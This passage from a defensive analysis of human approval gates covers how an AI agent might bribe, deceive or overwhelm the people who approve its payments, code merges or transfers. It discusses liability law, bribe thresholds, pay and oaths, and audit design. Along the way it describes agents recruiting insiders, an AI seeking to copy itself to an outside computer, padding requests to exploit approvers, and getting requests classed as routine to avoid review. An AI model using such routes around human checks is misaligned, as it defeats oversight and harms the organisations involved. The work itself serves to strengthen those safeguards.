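| Nobody | $30,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| The approver, through a separate channel | $300,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Someone else, through a separate channel | $300,000 | $192,000 to $511,000 | $192,000 to $300,000 |

The range in the last row assumes the recruiter has to bribe both people, as in the earlier case with two approvers. The lower figure applies if the first recruit can persuade the second. To make that harder, the system should choose the second person and contact them directly, so that the approver can't pick a friend or pass on a false answer.

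The best person to ask is often whoever would bear the loss. Someone who would lose $80,000 has no reason to confirm the payment for a $5,000 bribe. If the recruiter can gain no more than the victim loses, no bribe would leave both of them better off. The system can ask a supplier to confirm a request that redirects the supplier's payment. Before a support agent releases a customer's savings, the system can ask the customer, using contact details that the agent can't change.

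Asking the victim to confirm a request works less well if the victim expects a refund. A customer whose bank covers the loss could confirm a false transfer and share the proceeds. Victims can also be deceived, like the Coinbase customers who sent their own money to thieves. Sometimes the recruiter gains far more than any one victim loses. For example, an AI might place great value on copying itself to an outside computer, whose owner would lose only a few hours of processing time.

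At many gates, there is no suitable victim to ask for confirmation. A bad code merge may harm thousands of users, none of whom could review it. If an approver pays an invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist, no real supplier will complain about missing money. The company loses the money, and an employee who confirms the payment doesn't personally lose any of it.

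## Legal exposure and personal accountability

An employee who takes a bribe to confirm a false payment may lose their job or savings, or spend several years in prison. The risk of these penalties protects an approval gate better when a court or an employer can hold the employee responsible. The law is fairly clear about people who knew what they were doing, but much less clear about everyone else involved in a scheme that an AI started.

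### Whom the law can punish

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the legal researcher Joshua Krook applies English criminal law to AI agents that hire people. A person who knowingly helps to commit a crime can be guilty even if the recruiter is software that no court could convict. The helper must know the essential facts that make the act a crime, though deliberately not asking may count as knowing.

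An unwitting helper is usually what lawyers call an innocent agent, a person whom somebody else uses to commit a crime. In an old English case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife, who knew nothing about the poison. The rule normally shifts the blame from the person who performed the act to the person who planned it. If an AI planned it, there may be nobody to blame, because an AI is not a legal person and can't have criminal intent.

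Krook works through five scenarios and asks in each whether the user, the AI, its developer and the hired worker would be liable.

| Scenario | User | AI | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits a crime nobody asked for | No | No | No | If the worker knew |
| The user orders a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for negligence | If the worker knew |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | If the worker knew |
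| Several users instruct the agent | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | If the worker knew |
| Several agents work together | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | If the worker knew |

By Krook's count, one of the 20 combinations brings clear liability, ten bring it only under conditions such as knowledge or negligence, and nine bring none. The nine evidently include one of the developers whose liability is merely unlikely. The law has fewer gaps than this count suggests, because five of the nine are the AI itself. The unidentified user escapes because nobody can find them, a familiar problem with human criminals too. The combinations also aren't equally common, so nine in 20 is not the chance that a crime goes unpunished.

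The last column matters most for approval gates. A finance employee who takes $5,000 from a stranger for confirming a payment will struggle to claim ignorance, because people rarely pay employees extra for honest approvals. Someone who earned a few dollars for telephoning a library can claim it much more credibly. An approver whom the recruiter deceived has normally committed no crime either, though the employer may still dismiss them. The threat of prosecution therefore deters insiders from taking bribes far more than it deters strangers from taking odd jobs.

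Krook suggests that courts may come to expect hired workers to take reasonable care, such as by asking questions before accepting a huge transfer of money on an AI's instructions. This could deter some money mules, but it would achieve less when an agent divides a plan into errands that each look harmless. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who signed up to RentAHuman, describes a hypothetical case in which several workers each report one ordinary fact about the same person's day. None of them could learn the purpose from their own errand, however careful they were.

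The July 2026 commentary argues that existing contract and labour law was not written for such an arrangement. As of early December 2026, no law appears to specifically address AI agents that hire people.

### The companies behind the agent

Since no court can punish the AI, victims will seek redress from the company that built it or the company that deployed it. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article from the law firm Dickinson Wright, says the United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, but older rules already cover much of what agents do. A leading summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, a company whose AI agent bribed somebody couldn't escape liability by saying the agent had acted on its own. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar excuse in 2024, when Air Canada tried to deny responsibility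 for a wrong answer from its website's chatbot.

A California law, AB 316, also bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system acted autonomously, according to Bodaty's *As AI-Agent Liability Lands on Deployers* (2026), a press release from a company that sells approval software. Joanna Smykowski, a New York lawyer quoted in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, doubts that a company can avoid responsibility by saying its AI acted alone.

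Criminal cases are harder to bring because most American hacking laws require intentional or knowing conduct, as Dickinson Wright points out, and the company may not have known what its agent was doing. A civil negligence claim doesn't require either. The victim could argue that the company gave an agent a payment card and a messaging account without reasonable safeguards, when it should have known the risk. Courts may soon address this, because a non-profit and Florida's attorney general have each sued OpenAI, partly over what its agents did to other people's systems.

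The AI Agent Accountability Act, one of several bills in Congress on the subject, would extend federal hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Two senators announced it in October 2026. It would also make developers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The bill might cover an agent that broke into a system with a bribed employee's login, but it probably wouldn't cover one that paid a finance employee to approve an ordinary transfer, because that involves no hacking.

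The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, so that victims could bring product liability claims (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Another Senate bill, S. 5051, would have NIST identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and what its user has authorised it to do. Such standards could help an approver tell whether an agent is allowed to make a request. But according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill leaves open the question of liability when an agent exceeds its authority.

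Private contracts are pushing the cost of AI mistakes onto the companies that use agents. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, and Bodaty says that insurers are excluding AI incidents from general policies. This can help protect approval gates, because the company using an agent usually controls its spending limit and can read its messages, and liability gives that company a financial reason to look for attempted bribes. Liability has no effect on an agent whose owner is a criminal or can't be found.

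### What a bribe has to cover

An approver considering a bribe has a calculation of their own. Let q be the chance that taking the bribe leads to punishment, P the cost of the punishment to the approver, and m the sum it would take to overcome the approver's moral reluctance. The bribe is worth taking only if

bribe > q·P + m

If we assume a 40 per cent chance of punishment and a loss of $200,000, the first term, the expected loss from punishment, is $80,000. Even an approver with no scruples would refuse any payment below that. If the recruiter in the earlier case had to pay $80,000 instead of $5,000, the break-even value would rise from $90,000 to $340,000.

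| Chance of punishment | Cost to the approver | Lowest acceptable bribe, ignoring scruples |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| 1% | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| 40% | $20,000 | $8,000 |

Deterrence depends on how likely the approver thinks punishment is. The C&M Software employee in Brazil reportedly sold a login for about $2,700. If the employee valued their job and liberty at $200,000, the sale made sense only if they put the chance of punishment below about 1.4 per cent. Police arrested the employee within months. The employee may never have made this calculation, or the recruiter may have convinced them that the sale was safe. An organisation that investigates well but tells nobody about it loses much of the deterrent.

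The best available figures on what happens to employees who commit fraud come from the ACFE survey. Employers dismissed the perpetrator in 68 per cent of cases and referred 54 per cent of cases to law enforcement. Of those referrals, 72 per cent ended in a conviction, which implies a conviction in about 39 per cent of all cases. Two-thirds of the convictions came through a plea of guilty or no contest.

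Suppose dismissal costs an approver $100,000 and a conviction costs a further $250,000. At the survey's rates, the expected punishment after discovery is about $165,000. If the approver expects a 40 per cent chance of discovery, a bribe has to exceed $66,000 to be worth taking. At a 5 per cent chance, the threshold falls to about $8,300. Harsher sentences can't easily make up for such a low chance of discovery, because the expected punishment would have to rise eightfold to bring the threshold back to $66,000.

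These rates are probably too high for fraud in general, because the survey leaves out undiscovered and unsolved frauds, which went unpunished. It also over-represents large cases, which employers may well be more willing to report to the police.

Punishment also varies with seniority. Employers dismissed 75 per cent of ordinary employees who committed fraud but only 52 per cent of owners and executives. Twelve per cent of those owners and executives received no internal punishment, compared with 2 per cent of employees. Part of the explanation must be that nobody can dismiss an owner. Still, the people who can approve the largest payments seem to face the least risk from their employers. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for employees.

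Referrals to law enforcement fell from 69 per cent of cases in the survey's 2008 edition to 54 per cent in 2026. Among organisations that made no referral, 51 per cent said internal discipline was enough and 35 per cent feared bad publicity. Only a quarter of victims sued, although 82 per cent of those suits ended in a settlement or a judgment for the victim. An approver who knows that the company wants to avoid publicity can reasonably expect to leave quietly. A policy of always reporting bought approvals to the police would raise the price of a bribe even if detection did not improve, provided that staff believed the policy would be enforced.

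### Pay, bonds and oaths

An employer can also raise P by giving the approver more to lose. In 1974, the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed doing this for law enforcers by paying them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would cost them the difference for the rest of their careers. To avoid overpaying everyone, they suggested that each new recruit post a bond, collect the interest on it while employed, and get it back on retirement unless dismissed for misconduct.

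If an approver earns $10,000 a year more than any other employer would pay and expects to stay for ten years, dismissal would cost them $100,000 in extra pay, ignoring interest. A 40 per cent chance of punishment then adds $40,000 to the lowest bribe they would accept. A 1 per cent chance adds only $1,000, though the employer pays the same extra $10,000 a year.

Van Veldhuizen's *The Influence of Wages on Public Officials' Corruptibility* (2012) tested how pay affects bribe-taking, using 76 participants in Amsterdam, most of them students. Each participant playing a citizen played all 25 rounds with one official and could offer a bribe in each round. Every accepted bribe carried the same small risk of exposure and disqualification as in the Bonn experiment. The official could then make a choice that helped the citizen but took about 30 euro cents from a charity. Some officials earned the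 same basic wage as the citizen, and others earned more.

After some experience with the game, the low-paid officials accepted 91 per cent of bribes and the high-paid ones 38 per cent. Higher pay also reduced corrupt choices by 27 percentage points. A follow-up check suggested that wages may matter only when officials might get caught, as one would expect from Becker and Stigler's argument. This may also help explain why quadrupling the referee's fee made no clear difference in the joke-judging experiment, where a corrupt referee had no job to lose.

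Other evidence on pay is weaker. Van Veldhuizen found four field studies directly relevant. Two showed no robust link between public officials' wages and corruption, and two showed a small one. Earlier laboratory experiments had mixed results, and in one of them better-paid officials were more corrupt. So raising the pay of people who approve payments is reasonable to try if the company already catches a fair share of fraud, but is otherwise probably a waste of money.

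Bonds are cheaper in principle, because the employer can pay the interest out of what the money earns. But few finance clerks have $100,000 to hand over, and an employer short of cash would be tempted to invent misconduct to keep the bond. A pension or deferred bonus that the employee forfeits for proven corruption has a similar effect, though ideally someone outside the company would decide what counts as proof. Marketplaces could also hold a deposit from each agent's owner, so that owners who now risk only an account would risk money too.

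Oaths affect m, the approver's reluctance. *Committed Dishonesty*, by Zickfeld, Karg and colleagues, combines 226 results from experiments with 40,972 people in 23 countries. Signing an oath or pledge made people more honest by 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect that would move an average person to about the 61st percentile if honesty followed a bell curve. Commitment to another person or a group made people less honest by 0.22 standard deviations, nearly enough to cancel the effect of an oath. The paper also reports signs that journals had favoured positive results, so the true effects may be smaller.

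An oath takes almost no effort, so even a small effect could make it worthwhile. But people grow more loyal to their colleagues every day they work together, and many sign a code of conduct once and forget it. Attaching a specific promise to each approval might help, such as a statement that the signer personally phoned the supplier, although someone who has to sign it 40 times a day will soon stop reading it.

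### Valuing the signature more than the judgement

Human approvers may be poor at spotting a bad request even when nobody has corrupted them. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* interviews Tony Garcia, who runs security and engineering at the financial technology company Infineo. His coding agents can propose dozens of changes in a day, all requiring human approval, and he says people end up rubber-stamping them to get through them. Perhaps 99 per cent of what reviewers see is fine, so they miss the one change they should question. Garcia expects more organisations to suffer from overwhelmed reviewers than from manipulative agents.

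This is one manager's account and gives no error rate, but the arithmetic supports it. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of 40 changes a day needs six hours and 40 minutes. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee that agents often work too fast and produce too much for humans to supervise in detail.

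One response is to stop relying on the approver's judgement and value approval mainly for making somebody answerable. Bodaty builds its product around a named "person of record" for each important action and cites a 1979 IBM training rule that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. Bodaty has a commercial interest in this argument, but it deserves to be taken seriously because a person who can't tell whether a request is genuine can still refuse it, ask a colleague or report it, and will be more inclined to do so if the decision is recorded under their name.

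Suppose that calling a supplier takes $15 worth of an approver's time and trouble. If approving a bad payment without a call would cost the approver $20,000, calling makes sense whenever the chance that the request is bad exceeds about one in 1,300. If the only penalty is embarrassment equivalent to $100, the approver won't call until the chance reaches 15 per cent. An accountable approver therefore doesn't need to be good at detecting fraud, because accepting that it is possible is enough reason to call.

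This works better against a persuasive agent than asking the approver to think harder. Even if an agent that can outargue a champion debater convinces the approver that a request is 99 per cent certain to be genuine, the call will still be worth making. It works less well against exhaustion, because someone who approves requests without reading them never considers how likely they are to be bad.

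In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological research and found that only some kinds of accountability improve thinking as well as caution. People think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to somebody whose views they don't know. That person should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and how the decision was reached than about a particular result.

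In many workplaces, the approver knows that the boss wants the deal to go through, and nobody asks for reasons until something has gone wrong. Lerner and Tetlock found that people who know what their audience thinks tend to shift towards that view, and that people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. This kind of accountability might even help a recruiter who claims to speak for the boss.

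Accountability can also make certain errors worse. In some experiments, people who expected to justify a judgement gave more weight to irrelevant information, apparently because they were trying to take everything into account. An agent that pads its request with pages of detail could exploit the approvers who are trying hardest, which is another reason to make it submit requests on a short form.

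### When the signer has no real control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the crew of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to sort out a confusing emergency.

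A named approver could easily end up taking the blame. Dickinson Wright lists the people who may be behind a harmful agent as the developer, the vendor, the business using it and the employee who deployed it. The employee has the least money and legal support, and a signed approval makes them easy to identify. If that person had 40 requests to review in one morning and no practical way to refuse any of them, naming them mostly helps everyone else avoid blame.

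Punishing approvers for failures they couldn't have prevented is unfair, and it also weakens the gate. Punishment deters an approver from taking a bribe only to the extent that taking it increases the expected punishment. Suppose an approver who takes a bribe has a 40 per cent chance of losing $200,000. If an honest approver risks nothing, the lowest acceptable bribe is $80,000. If an honest approver already has a 30 per cent chance of the same loss, the bribe adds only ten percentage points of risk, and the lowest acceptable bribe falls to $20,000. Careful people will also avoid the job, leaving it to those who don't read what they sign or don't expect to stay long.

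Fear of blame can also keep a deceived approver from ringing the bank while the money can still be recovered. It is fairer and more useful to punish approvers for skipping the required phone call, but not for believing a skilful lie after making it. Someone who promptly reports their own honest mistake should be treated better than someone who waits.

Other approvers have little to lose. Lawyers call a person judgement-proof if they have no assets worth suing for. An approver with $10,000 in savings who plans to resign next month can't lose $200,000 in a civil court, even if their contract makes them liable for it. If prison seems unlikely, a bribe of little more than $4,000 outweighs a 40 per cent chance of losing those savings. The outsourced support agents in the Coinbase case were in a similar position. A company can withdraw approval rights as soon as somebody gives notice, and can keep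 its largest approvals away from people it has given little reason to stay.

An approver who is being coerced weighs the punishment for approving against what the recruiter will do if they refuse, and a threat to a child outweighs almost any fine. Heavy penalties can even give the recruiter something to threaten them with. Someone who takes $500 for a small favour has given the recruiter evidence that could cost them $200,000, and the recruiter can then demand the next approval without paying. The remedy is to make approvers better off confessing than obeying, by offering leniency to anyone who reports early and a confidential way to report that bypasses their manager.

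### Conditions for a signature that protects

Some recent laws specify what a human overseer needs. The European Union's directive on platform work, which governments had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, covers companies that manage workers through apps. According to Dnews' *Υποχρεωτικός ανθρώπινος έλεγχος στις ψηφιακές πλατφόρμες*, a Greek report on the new rules, the people who oversee the algorithms must be trained and have real authority to override automated decisions. The employer may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job, and the platform remains responsible for complying with the law.

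Someone who approves an agent's payments needs similar protection, because the right to refuse means little if refusing three requests in a week leads to a bad appraisal. Keeping the company liable alongside the approver also matters, because only the company can decide to send fewer requests or hire a second reviewer. If it can shift the whole loss onto the approver, it has no financial reason to do either.

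California's No Robo Bosses Act, signed in September 2026, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they fire or discipline somebody. A human who approves the system's decision must also supply their own evidence for it, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). The state labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors will enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026). It takes effect in July 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how well it works.

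The same requirement would suit payments. The approver could enter the account number the supplier read out over the phone and the time of the call, and the company could check the call against its phone records. An auditor could then tell an approver who did the check from one who only clicked, without deciding whose judgement was better. A free-text explanation would be less useful, because the approver could ask a chatbot to write it.

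Somebody also has to review these records before a disaster. Lerner and Tetlock's findings favour an auditor from outside the approver's team who picks approvals at random, including ones that turned out well, and asks how the approver checked them. Planted test requests would help detect fatigue. If one request in 50 is fake, an approver who approves 40 a day without checking them has about a 55 per cent chance of approving at least one fake on the first day and a 98 per cent chance within a working week. A corrupt approver could easily pass this test by rejecting every fake and approving only the one bad request they had been paid to approve, so the random audits have to cover approvers who seem careful too.

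The signer has to receive few enough requests to review each one properly. Garcia's rule is to reserve human review for whatever the company can't undo, and to have other agents check the rest and pick out what a person should see. Cutting 40 requests a day to four would leave 40 minutes of review, at ten minutes each. But an agent could then avoid needing a signature by getting its request classed as routine, so fixed rules are safer here too.
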